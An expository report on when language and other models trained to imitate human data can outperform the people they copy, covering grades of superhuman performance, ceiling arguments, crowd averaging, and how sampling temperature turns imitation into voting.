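# Where models trained to imitate humans would exceed humans first, and what that means for oversight

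## What it means for a model trained on people to exceed them

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It gets most of its knowledge from being trained to predict an enormous body of writing, nearly all of it by people. The same method works on other records of human behaviour. A chess model can learn from the moves of ordinary players, and an image model from the labels people attach to photographs. These models are trained to match what people did, whether or not the people were right, so it is not obvious how a model could do a task better than the people who supplied its examples. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether human performance is a ceiling for such models and found surprisingly little written on the question. In this report, "overshoot" means that a model trained to copy people does a task better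 than the people it copied.

### How these models learn

Imitation training means training a model to predict what people wrote or did next, with no reward for doing the task well. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes how this works for text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer used, so it is small when that probability was high and large when it was low. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process over trillions of tokens. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so if the writer got a sum wrong, the model is trained to predict the wrong answer.

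A base model has been trained to imitate text and has had no further training. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may produce a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions tend to come in lists (an example from *What Broke & Why*, Verma's 2026 practical book on the later stages of training). Developers usually then train the model on questions paired with good written answers. Cunningham counts this as imitation too, but of a narrower group, the paid workers who wrote the answers.

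In reward training, by contrast, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human raters, often through a smaller network that predicts what they would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Because the attempts are the model's own, it can find a method that no person demonstrated, and the update will reinforce that method if it scores well. Released models have generally had further training after the first stage. Anthropic, for instance, describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as pretrained on large and varied datasets and then trained further. So when a released model beats people at something, we can't tell from the result alone which kind of training was responsible.

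Temperature, a setting used after training, controls how a program picks each token from the list of probabilities a model outputs. In Barolo's illustration, a model that has read "The study found that" might give 8 per cent to "participants", 6 per cent to "women" and 5 per cent to "men", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens as often as the model predicts them, so "participants" comes up 8 times in 100. Near 0, it picks "participants" every time. Temperatures in between favour the likelier tokens to a lesser degree. At 0.5, for example, the program squares each probability and rescales, which raises the ratio of "participants" to "women" from 8 to 6 to 16 to 9. A good imitator at temperature 1 therefore makes people's mistakes about as often as people do, while at temperature 0 it gives only the most common answer, whether or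 not that answer is a mistake.

### Four grades of "superhuman"

Cunningham distinguishes four meanings of "better than people". In his notation, *q* is a question, *a(q)* is the correct answer, *ā(q)* is the computer's answer, and *âᵢ(q)* is the answer of person *i*, out of *n* people. E is the average over questions. He squares the errors, so errors in either direction count the same and large errors count for more.

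| Grade | The model's error is no greater than | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the people's errors | E[(a(q) − ā(q))²] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a(q) − âᵢ(q))²] |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer | E[(a(q) − ā(q))²] ≤ E[(a(q) − (1/n) Σᵢ âᵢ(q))²] |
| Strong | the error of the best person | E[(a(q) − ā(q))²] ≤ minᵢ E[(a(q) − âᵢ(q))²] |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | E[(a(q) − ā(q))²] ≤ E[minᵢ (a(q) − âᵢ(q))²] |

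(Cunningham's own formulas have two slips, which the table corrects. They use both *n* and *m* for the number of people, and the fourth takes the minimum of signed errors, where his description calls for the smallest error.)

An invented example shows how far apart the grades can lie. Three people and a model estimate the heights of three towers, in metres.

| | Tower 1 | Tower 2 | Tower 3 | Mean squared error |
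|---|---|---|---|---|
| True height | 50 | 80 | 20 | |
| Ada | 50 | 83 | 17 | 6 |
| Ben | 56 | 74 | 20 | 24 |
| Carla | 47 | 80 | 26 | 15 |
| Averaged answer of the three | 51 | 79 | 21 | 1 |
| Closest person on each tower | 50 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Model | 52 | 78 | 22 | 4 |

The model's error is 4. It passes the weak grade because the three people's errors average 15, and the strong grade because Ada, the best of the three, has an error of 6. It fails the medium grade, even though that sounds easier than the strong one, because the average of the three people's answers is off by only a metre each time. It also fails the super-strong grade because, for every tower, one of the three people gave exactly the right answer.

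Now suppose that Ben and Carla both guess 6 metres higher on every tower. Ada's error is still 6, but the error of the averaged answer jumps from 1 to about 20. A model with an error of 10 would now pass the medium grade and fail the strong one. This is why Cunningham says that nobody can rank those two grades in general. (Strictly, the medium and super-strong grades have no fixed order either. Two people who miss by the same amount in opposite directions average out to the exact answer, though neither of them has it.)

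The two versions of the example differ in the kind of error people make. Scattered errors vary from person to person or from day to day, so they cancel out when many answers are combined. Shared errors go in the same direction for most people, so they remain after the answers are combined.

Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the first three grades, by giving steadier answers than people do and by drawing on the right specialist for each question. The fourth would take something more, such as combining facts that no single person knows, or using knowledge that people act on but can't put into words. The main experimental work focuses on the third grade. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data. That is a much stronger claim than beating the average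 test-taker, which is often all that headlines about "superhuman" performance report.

### Doing badly, and by what measure

All four grades rely on *a(q)*, the correct answer, so we can observe overshoot only where somebody knows that answer.

Headroom is the gap between how well people do a task and how well it could be done from the same information. A difficult task can have no headroom. For example, people can't predict fair coin tosses better than chance, but neither can anything else. Multiplying six-digit numbers mentally has a lot of headroom, because people do it poorly even though the two numbers contain all the information needed. If a forecaster does worse than someone who has read tomorrow's newspaper, that gap doesn't count as headroom, because the reader has more information.

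Showing that people are bad at a task therefore requires a standard that doesn't come from people, and some tasks have one. The rules of chess determine who won, and Zhang and colleagues could rate their chess models by playing them against Stockfish, a chess program that is independent of the players in the training data. Arithmetic answers can be proved, and forecasts can be checked against what happened.

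In other tasks, human judgement determines the right answer. Cunningham's example is reading comprehension, where a sentence means roughly what the average person takes it to mean, so models usually have almost no room to exceed people. There are exceptions, such as the sentence made up only of the word "buffalo", which is grammatical though hardly anyone can parse it unprompted. When a model does beat people on this kind of test, Cunningham thinks either the model was more consistent than they were, or they were amateurs and experts wrote the answer key.

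Image recognition is a more awkward case. Whether a dog was in front of the camera is a matter of fact, but the usual tests treat human labels as the answer, so a model that spotted a dog every labeller had missed would lose a point. Cunningham suggests that testers could take new photographs of known dogs, or blur existing photographs to make the task hard while the answer remains known. Without a change like these, a test can show a model catching up with people, but can show it exceeding them only in the weaker senses.

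### Why the tasks have no common scale

People's abilities on different tasks are also hard to compare, because their scores depend on how hard the test writers made each test. Suppose somebody gets 60 per cent of yes-or-no forecasts right and correctly matches 80 per cent of pairs of face photographs. This doesn't show that people are worse at forecasting than at reading faces, because a set of darker photographs would reverse the order.

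Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that test scores can often show who is more able, but rarely by how much. Inferring ability from a score takes two steps, first from the score to what the test measured, and then from that to the ability one cares about. Both steps can be loose if the claim is only about order, so whoever scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths. A claim about size needs both steps to be almost exact. Scoring six out of ten when somebody else scores four does not make a person 50 per cent better at maths. Sprinting is an exception, since a person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. Football is more typical. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in the playground, but no natural unit measures either gap.

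More elaborate scores do not solve this problem. IQ tests turn a person's rank into a position on a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test-makers defined it that way. Chess ratings are better because they convert into odds of winning, which are a real quantity, but those odds cannot serve as a unit for other abilities. Lewis doubts that they fully capture even chess ability. The best engines never lose to a human, but one may still hesitate to call them infinitely better, since much of that record comes from never making a clear mistake.

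Which abilities look poor also depends on who is judging. Lewis imagines a bat scientist reporting, "Humans: astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". Human test scores roughly follow a common pattern because human brains are much alike. Language models' scores also follow a common pattern, for a similar reason, but it matches the human one only loosely, so there is little reason to expect tasks to have the same order of difficulty for models as for people.

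Some researchers still want a common scale. On the *ADELE technical blog*, Zhou and colleagues propose fixing a moderate set of basic capabilities in advance, whereas other researchers extract them afterwards from existing benchmarks. This would give testers a shared vocabulary for what each task demands. Lewis presses the separate question of whether a step on one of these scales equals a step on another.

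Lewis allows that people can often rank gaps by size without having a unit for them. For example, the difference in "democraticness" between the United States and North Korea is plainly greater than the difference between Iceland and the United States. Headroom can be compared in the same way. The gap between mental arithmetic and a pocket calculator is plainly larger than the gap between an ordinary reader's grasp of a simple sentence and the best possible grasp of it. Many tasks fall between these extremes and can't be told apart this way, so a test of any theory about headroom should not rely on them.

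### The hypothesis and three views of it

The hypothesis under test is that models trained on people exceed them first at tasks people do badly relative to their other abilities, where there is clearly a lot of room for improvement. One network and one training method have to handle everything from long division to condolence letters, so the model's strengths and weaknesses need not match people's. As its general level rises, it should pass the human level first where that level is low. One reason for doubt is that people may do a task badly because most of them believe the same false thing. In that case the training text repeats the error, and a faithful imitator will repeat it too.

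How much weight each consideration deserves depends on what imitation can achieve in the first place, and on that there are three views.

The first view holds that imitation levels off at about the level of the best people. Verma writes that a model that imitates a demonstrator can "at best, become as good as the demonstrator", and that more demonstrations will not help because they set the limit. If so, imitation alone cannot take a model clearly past people, even on tasks where much better performance is possible. That would require reward training, and should happen first where answers are easy to score.

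According to the second view, a model trained on many people isn't bound by the limits of any one of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that a language model "is not even trained to mimic a person"; it mimics a large group, whose members make different mistakes and know different things. Models should then exceed humans early on tasks where people make different mistakes or expertise is divided among many people, and late or never where people make the same mistakes. The timing could therefore differ greatly between two tasks with equal room for improvement over human performance.

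The third view, from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), is that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. Someone can write down the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, just by multiplying, but a program that predicts the same line has to factor the product, which is far harder. On this view, training keeps favouring greater ability past the human level, and the order in which models pass people at different skills depends on which skills help to predict text, not necessarily on headroom. The extra ability might not show, because the most likely continuation of a human's question is still an ordinary human answer.

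## The view that imitation levels off near the best humans

People who expect imitation to level off near the best humans usually begin by answering an argument for fast progress. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, passed human level and kept improving, because nothing about that level is special to a machine. On this argument, a language model quickly approaching human level at law or medicine should soon be far above it too.

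Proponents of the ceiling reply that AlphaGo Zero and language models improve for different reasons. AlphaGo Zero got better by winning, and it could always win more. A language model in imitation training gets better by matching what people wrote, so once it matches the best of them it has nothing better to copy, and progress should slow somewhere near peak human performance. Proponents made this case in late 2023, months after GPT-4, and called it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far past the human range. When critics pressed them, they narrowed the claim. They did not rule out superhuman abilities in bigger language models, but said that the main source of improvement would stop working near the human level and that other methods, probably slower ones, would have to take over.

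Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compares this leveling off to the growth of a poor country, which can be fast while the country adopts techniques that richer countries have already developed, but slows when it has to invent its own. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he accepts that language models can surpass people at certain tasks, but expects "at least a slow-down in the learning curve" near the top of the human range.

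Ord thinks the slowdown may already have happened. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2025, he pointed to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times the computation of GPT-4. According to news reports, OpenAI was disappointed with the results. It launched the model quietly and soon announced plans to retire it. Ord added that the size of any slowdown is hard to measure and that not everyone sees one.

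Even if Ord is right about GPT-4.5, the limits of human ability need not be the cause. Ord says that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times more computation, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that companies were running out of good text. Either problem would slow progress at any level of ability. If human ability were the limit, gains should stop on each task as the model reaches the level of the best people at it, and continue on tasks where it is still well below them. We can't tell from one disappointing model whether that happened.

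### What a perfect imitator would write

To say more exactly what a model is approaching, proponents separate three probability distributions over text.

| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| W_Ω | The true odds of every continuation of every passage. These cover writing from our world and from similar worlds that might have been, including some slightly in the future, with more distant worlds counting for less. |
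| W_Text | The best that a neural network of practical size could learn from all existing text, with a large but finite amount of computation, such as a year's use of all the world's computers. |
| W_i | An actual language model, which has seen less text and makes poorer use of it. |

Actual models approximate W_Text, which in turn approximates W_Ω. Proponents compare an actual model to a drunk expert. In this comparison, making the model larger is like sobering the expert up, which brings their work closer to their best but not beyond it.

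Proponents think W_Ω itself would be far more clever than a very good writer. To predict every author correctly, it would need a model of each person as complex as the person. It could also identify which proposed scientific theories were plausible next steps, so it would probably contain knowledge that nobody has yet. Extracting that knowledge would be harder, because a passage describing radically new technology is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from a more advanced world, and W_Ω would continue it accordingly.

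The ceiling therefore depends a good deal on how far W_Text falls short of W_Ω. W_Text reflects only what people wrote about the world, so it may not capture facts that few people have described, or that most have described badly. This seems plausible, but the 2023 argument includes no estimate of the size of the shortfall.

People also did not produce all the text that models are trained on. Some of it is tables, logs and the output of statistical programs, and a model that learned to predict these well would be doing something no unaided person can do. People also use tools for much of their own writing. Someone who publishes the product of two long numbers, for example, has almost certainly used a calculator. Any ceiling would therefore be set by what people wrote with time, tools and a chance to correct mistakes, which can be well above what they could do on the spot.

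### How much a model can work out per token

Proponents also say that limited computation per token can keep a model below the level of the written record. A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through the network with a fixed amount of computation. That is enough to retrieve stored knowledge and apply simple rules, but it leaves little room for a long calculation.

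Suppose a passage reads "The remainder when", then a 352-digit number, then "is divided by", then a 219-digit number, then "is". W_Ω would usually continue with the right answer, since whoever wrote the sentence presumably had a computer. W_Text would almost always get it wrong, because it would have to finish the division before writing the first digit. (Proponents allow that some shortcut might exist for remainders, and would be more confident of an example that asked for prime factors.)

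This per-token limit applies to answers given at once. A model that writes out its working can spread a calculation over thousands of forward passes, and proponents accepted in 2023 that this could help significantly. Developers have since used reward training to make models write out their working at great length. Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ran to as many as 32,000 tokens. The limit is a reason to expect a base model to be poor at mental arithmetic, but a weak reason to expect a general ceiling on released models.

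### How far averaging can help

Proponents accept that an imitator can beat a typical person. They agree that a model trained on human image labels can be cheaper and more consistent than the labellers, and that the most common label is often better than one labeller's choice. But they doubt that training on human labels can produce vastly superhuman classification.

An invented example shows why. People label 1,000 photographs as either dogs or wolves, and the testers know which animal each photograph shows. On each of 950 photographs, 85 per cent of labellers are right. The other 50 have misleading backgrounds, and only 30 per cent of labellers get each of them right. A typical labeller therefore scores about 82 per cent. A model that has learned exactly how often people give each label to each photograph, and always gives the most common one, is right on all of the 950 and wrong on all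 of the 50, so it scores 95 per cent.

That is a large improvement over the typical labeller, but more labels of the same kind would not raise the model's accuracy further. They would only increase the probability it gives to the wrong answer on the last 50 photographs. At a temperature of 1, the model would also copy the labellers' mistakes and lose the improvement. Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at that temperature cannot beat the best source.

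### Copying what people know, but not how they learn

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a separate argument for a ceiling. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he writes that imitation gives a model powerful abilities quickly, but with a "natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also learned from its own games. AlphaZero had nobody to copy, so reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going well past that level took little more. People can also develop abilities without anyone to copy. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one together, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and Byrnes doubts that a language model that had never seen grammatical text would do the same.

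He thinks imitation leaves out continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current language models lack this ability. Their parameters stay fixed after training, and usually nothing from even a long conversation carries over to the next one.

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the argument in full. In its example, a program learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, starting from random play and adjusting its parameters over a million rounds of practice. A second model watches the whole process and learns to predict each move, and its developers then freeze its parameters. To go on improving as the first program would, the frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes without changing any of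 its own. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this by discovering the program's learning rule and running it, but Byrnes thinks no practical imitator could. He similarly argues that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but can't imitate the learning that happens during that month.

In the discussion below the post, Byrnes proposes an experiment that nobody had run when he wrote. Developers would remove everything connected with linear algebra from a model's training text, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask it to build on the subject. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because the textbooks explain each unfamiliar idea in terms of other unfamiliar ideas, and the model has to make sense of them from scratch in every forward pass. Any notes it wrote along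 the way would only add to the text it has to make sense of. A student would be lost at first too, but after some weeks her brain would have changed, and the same sentences would make sense to her.

One commenter replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself, so that later passes would start from a version of the idea it had already processed. Byrnes doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never encountered matrices. The experiment could settle this disagreement.

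Another commenter found Byrnes persuasive but thought he had made a slightly different point, that this type of network can't learn continually while it runs, even if it is trained on examples of continual learning. That seems right, and it weakens his case against imitation in particular, because a model frozen after reward training would have the same problem. Developers could ease the problem by regularly retraining a model on its own notes. Byrnes answers that any learning would then come from the retraining and not from imitation. This is fair as a matter of definition, but it makes his argument less informative about whole systems, which developers can retrain whenever they like.

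A chess experiment proposed in the same debate would test imitation more directly. AlphaZero would train only until it reached a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. A second model would study every stage of that progress and then, with its parameters frozen, have to continue it to 3500, far above any human player. Sceptics are sure the second model would fail. At least one defender of imitation expects a future model to succeed, provided it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero did.

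### What the view allows and predicts

Even if the quality of a model's single answers levels off near the best humans, the model can have other advantages. Models work fast and cheaply. In mid-2023, GPT-4 cost roughly 60 US cents for as much text as a person types in an hour. Models also cover far more subjects than any one person, so a model could outscore every individual on a test drawn from fifty fields even if a specialist in each field did better on that field's questions.

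Models can also take time that people don't have. People usually answer better when they think carefully than when they answer quickly, so a model whose quick answers were at human level might exceed people by checking and revising them. Proponents suggest that this advantage alone might stop at what groups of people could do by working slowly and carefully. But developers could train a new model on the improved answers and repeat the process, and then the people who wrote the original text would no longer set the limit.

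The ceiling also doesn't apply to abilities that come from the training process itself. Unlike its knowledge of the law, a model's skill at finding patterns in text isn't copied from people, so that skill could pass the human level without slowing down.

If imitation levels off near the best humans, a model's lead over typical people on ordinary tasks will depend on how far typical people fall below the best. Two invented tasks, scored out of 100, show how this differs from a prediction based on headroom.

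| | Typical person | Best person | Best possible from the same information | Model, if the ceiling holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 50 | 90 | 95 | about 90 |
| Task B | 50 | 55 | 95 | about 55 |

Typical people score 45 points below the maximum on both tasks, so that gap alone gives no reason to expect the model to beat them by more on one task than on the other. If imitation levels off near the best humans, the model should beat the typical person by about 40 points on Task A and about 5 on Task B. Averaging might add a little to either margin. A score of 80 on Task B from a model trained only by imitation would be strong evidence against this view.

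Byrnes's argument predicts instead that models will do worst on tasks that require months of building new ideas on top of other new ideas. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, a conversation with the podcast host Liron in early 2026, he softened his wording, withdrawing the term "plateau" because it implied that language models would stop improving in every respect. He now says that in some respects they will never match a human brain. He had held no firm view on how far they would get, but supposed that he would have guessed too low if forced to guess beforehand.

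Byrnes attributes the models' success at mathematical olympiads to the tens of thousands of published problems, which use a limited number of techniques. He says programming has had a vast supply of public code and billions of dollars' worth of specialised training. Liron objected that pointing to similarity explains little, since all physical things are made of the same few building blocks and all proofs use the same few rules. This is a strong objection when someone identifies the similarity only after a model has succeeded. Byrnes did make one prediction in advance. If he spent a year inventing a complicated and unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, he would expect to use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, though he called this a guess.

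## The view that a model of many people beats each of them

The ceiling argument compares a model with the best person it copied. On the second view, a model can beat that person because it learns to predict many people. How much it gains on a given task depends mainly on how correlated people's mistakes are.

### What averaging removes

Suppose two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. One says 90 and the other says 130, so their squared errors are 100 and 900, or 500 on average. The average of the two guesses is 110, which has a squared error of only 100. Each guess is 20 away from 110, so the spread between the guesses (their average squared distance from their mean) is 400. The average squared error of the two people (500) equals the squared error of their average guess (100) plus the spread (400).

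They add up for any set of guesses. Write *a* for the true value, *âᵢ* for the guess of person *i*, and *m* for the average guess. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*âᵢ* − *a* = (*âᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *a*)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(*âᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *a*). The cross term disappears when we average over people, because distances above and below a mean cancel. What remains is

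(1/n) Σᵢ (*âᵢ* − *a*)² = (*m* − *a*)² + (1/n) Σᵢ (*âᵢ* − *m*)²

People's average squared error equals the squared error of their averaged answer plus the spread of their answers, measured as variance. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) traces this identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. Since the spread can't be negative, the averaged answer never has a larger squared error than people have on average. With many people, the spread is the scattered error, and the squared error of the averaged answer is the shared error.

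The identity does not guarantee that the average beats every individual. In the example, the person who said 90 did exactly as well as the average. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined almost 10,000 sets of forecasts that professional economists had made for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The averaged forecast beat every individual less than 2 per cent of the time. That is a very demanding test, because in a group of a few dozen somebody is usually closer by luck, and it may be a different person each time. It is more telling that the average beat most of the individuals less than 70 per cent of the time. In simulations where forecasters shared no error, the average nearly always beat most of them, so real economists evidently often miss in the same direction.

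A model also doesn't automatically give the average. If its training penalizes squared error, it learns to answer 110. A language model trained on the same two guesses learns that 90 and 130 are equally likely. At a temperature of 1 it writes one or the other, so its average squared error is 500, the same as the people's. To get 110 from it, someone would have to draw many answers and average them.

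The answers to many questions can't be averaged, because each is either right or wrong. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) derive exact identities of this kind for several measures of error, including the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. They find none for right-or-wrong scoring, where disagreement can help or hurt depending on how the answers are distributed.

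### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham lists five ways for an imitator to exceed people, and the simplest is removing noise. In his mathematical model, a computer given everything one person has seen, and which generalizes as she does, will answer every question exactly as she would. If her answers also contain random noise, a computer given enough of them will answer better than she does.

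The second mechanism is specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. It will also sound like an astrologer on astrology, so specialization doesn't always make its answers more accurate. An image model could also benefit from specialization if pediatricians labelled the scans of children and vets labelled the scans of animals.

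Interpolation, the third, combines what different people know into an answer that none of them could give. In Cunningham's model, every answer is a sum of hidden numbers, and each question adds some of them and subtracts others. Suppose the hidden numbers are 10, 3 and 2, and that Dana and Eli see only the signs and the totals. Dana has seen that 10 + 3 + 2 gives 15 and that 10 − 3 + 2 gives 9. She can work out that the second number is 3 and that the other two add up to 12, but not how the 12 divides. Eli has seen that 10 + 3 + 2 gives 15 and that 10 + 3 − 2 gives 11, so he knows that the third number is 2 and that the first two add up to 13. Neither can be sure of 10 − 3 − 2. A model trained on both their records can calculate it by subtracting twice 3 and twice 2 from 15, which gives 5.

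This works because Dana and Eli recorded only what they had seen. If they also wrote down guesses about everything else, the model would learn from those too, and Cunningham conjectures that it would then learn the average of their beliefs. The table assumes, as his model does, that each person splits an unknown total evenly. Dana therefore takes the first and third numbers to be 6 each, and Eli takes the first and second to be 6.5 each.

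| Question | Truth | Dana | Eli | Model, if they record only what they saw | Model, if they also write down guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 + 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 − 3 + 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 10 + 3 − 2 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 − 3 − 2 | 5 | −3 | −2 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Mean squared error | | 32 | 24.5 | 0 | 21.1 |

With the guesses included, the model does worse than Dana on the question only she had seen, and worse than Eli on the question only he had seen. Its overall error is still slightly smaller than either of theirs, but most of its advantage is gone. On the last question both people guess far too low, so averaging their guesses hardly helps.

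The example also assumes that the model generalizes as well as people do. Cunningham drops that assumption in a later note, *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025). He suggests that language models have seen more than any person but are worse at generalizing to new cases, which would make them good at common problems and bad at rare ones. If so, a model can surpass the people who wrote its training text only on subjects that the text covers thoroughly.

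Cunningham's fourth mechanism is that a model may start from different assumptions (priors) than people do and find a pattern they missed. For example, a model might be trained on old astronomical records that contain a cycle their authors had not noticed. If it is asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as an astronomer of the time would, mistakes included. If it is instead given the opening of an observation record for that date, it might continue with the planet's true position. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people this way.

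The fifth is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. Many people can recognise a persuasive piece of writing but couldn't write one as good. A model that has learned their judgements can search for text that they would rate highly. Cunningham's example is a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, though he says it is unclear whether the human writers were aiming for the standard the raters used. The model learned people's taste by imitation, but it learned to satisfy that taste by being rewarded for summaries people liked, so the example is weak evidence of what imitation alone can do.

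### How a lower temperature turns copying into voting

Zhang and colleagues work out when a copy can beat the best of its sources. They assume *k* experts, each of whom answers a question *x* with answer *y* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). An expert picked at random, with equal odds, supplies each training answer. A model with unlimited data and no limit on what it can learn will then reproduce the average of the experts:

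*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/k) Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*)

Let *R* be the average reward over the test questions, for example the share of correct answers. Transcendence means that the model's *R* is greater than the largest *R*(*fᵢ*). This can't happen at a temperature of 1, because the model gives each expert's answers 1/*k* of the time. Its score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

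If 40 per cent of people answer a five-option question correctly and 15 per cent choose each of the four wrong answers, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 is right 40 per cent of the time. At temperature 0 it always gives the most common answer, so it is always right. It has learned nothing new, and a vote among the people it imitates would give the same result. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model at a low enough temperature beats the best person it imitates if and only if it would also do so by always giving its most likely answer.

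Very different groups of people can produce the same 40 and 15 per cent:

- One person knows the answer a quarter of the time, at random, and otherwise guesses among all five options. She is right 40 per cent of the time, 25 per cent from knowledge and 15 per cent from luck. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low-temperature copy of a single noisy expert like this beats the expert.
- Four specialists each know one quarter of the subjects perfectly and guess on the rest. On every question one of them knows the answer and three are guessing, which again gives 40 per cent. Each of them also scores 40 per cent on a test that covers all the subjects evenly. The low-temperature copy gets everything right, and Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this too.
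- The same 40 per cent of people are right on every question, and everyone else is always wrong. The best people already have a perfect score, so a model that always gives the likeliest answer can only equal them, although it still does far better than a typical person.

Whether a model could beat the best person depends on both the share of people who get each question right and whether the same people are right each time.

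The proofs assume unlimited data, and a vote among a limited number of people can go wrong. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, prove that in a large enough group the right option will almost certainly get the most votes if each voter is likelier to choose it than any other single option, even if voters are right much less than half the time. They calculate that if each voter has a 35 per cent chance of choosing the right option, a 20 per cent chance of choosing the most popular wrong one, and a 15 per cent chance of choosing each of three others, the right option wins outright about 51 per cent of the time with 11 voters and 97 per cent of the time with 101. If the chances are 21 per cent for the right option and between 19 and 20 per cent for each of the others, it wins outright only 31 per cent of the time, even with 301 voters.

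With a hundred specialists instead of four, one would know the answer to each question and 99 would guess, so the right option would get 20.8 per cent of the answers and each wrong one 19.8 per cent. A model would need a great many answers to detect that difference. Learning from similar questions together would help, but the guarantee for specialists is much weaker in practice when each knows very little and guesses about everything else.

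Low temperature can also fail as a vote when answers are more than one token long. Suppose that in the five-option example the right answer begins with "Port" and all four wrong answers begin with "San". The first token is then "San" with 60 per cent probability and "Port" with 40. A program that always picks the likeliest next token will start with "San" and be wrong every time, even though the right answer is the most common one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature token by token is different from favouring the likeliest complete answers, and say that people often confuse the two.

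Karan and Du's own method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep versions with a higher overall probability under the base model. Without further training, base models using this method came close to the results of reward training on a set of mathematics problems and exceeded them on some programming tasks. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the probability distribution that such methods target directly and found erratic gains. They conclude that the benefit comes from selecting answers that already have a high probability under the base model. Either way, sampling a base model at temperature 1 can greatly understate what it has learned from imitation.

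### When people share a mistake

In another case, 40 per cent of people are still right, but 45 per cent choose the same wrong option and 5 per cent choose each of the other three. People's accuracy and the room for improvement are unchanged, but the most likely answer is now wrong, so the model at temperature 0 is always wrong.

| Temperature | Right when errors are scattered (40, 15, 15, 15, 15) | Right when most errors are shared (40, 45, 5, 5, 5) |
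|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 24% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature slightly helps even with the shared mistake, because it removes the rare wrong answers first. If the temperature is lowered further, the shared mistake crowds out the right answer. Drawing more answers from the model and taking a vote doesn't solve this. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a short proof that as the number of answers grows, the chance that the right answer outvotes a given wrong one tends to 1 if the right answer is likelier, and to 0 if it is less likely.

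A real test will contain both kinds of question. If people are right 40 per cent of the time on every question, a model that always gives the likeliest answer will beat the typical person as long as fewer than 60 per cent of the questions have such a shared mistake. If the best person scores 80 per cent, the model will beat them only if fewer than 20 per cent do. So a modest number of popular misconceptions can leave a model well ahead of most people but still behind the best.

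### What has to be in the training text

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three routes to transcendence, each with different requirements for the training data. One, which they call skill denoising, is the voting just described. It needs sources who write about the same questions and make independent mistakes. They tested all three routes on models trained with invented facts.

Skill selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that experts write more of the text on their own subjects. Take two experts, *a* and *b*. Let *r*ₐ and *r*_b be their expected rewards on a question, and let *g*ₐ and *g*_b be the shares of the text on that question that each of them wrote. A model at temperature 1 earns *g*ₐ*r*ₐ + *g*_b*r*_b. To beat *a* on average it needs E[*g*_b(*r*_b − *r*ₐ)] > 0, and to beat *b* it needs E[*g*ₐ(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)] > 0, where E is the average over test questions.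 Adding the two gives

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0

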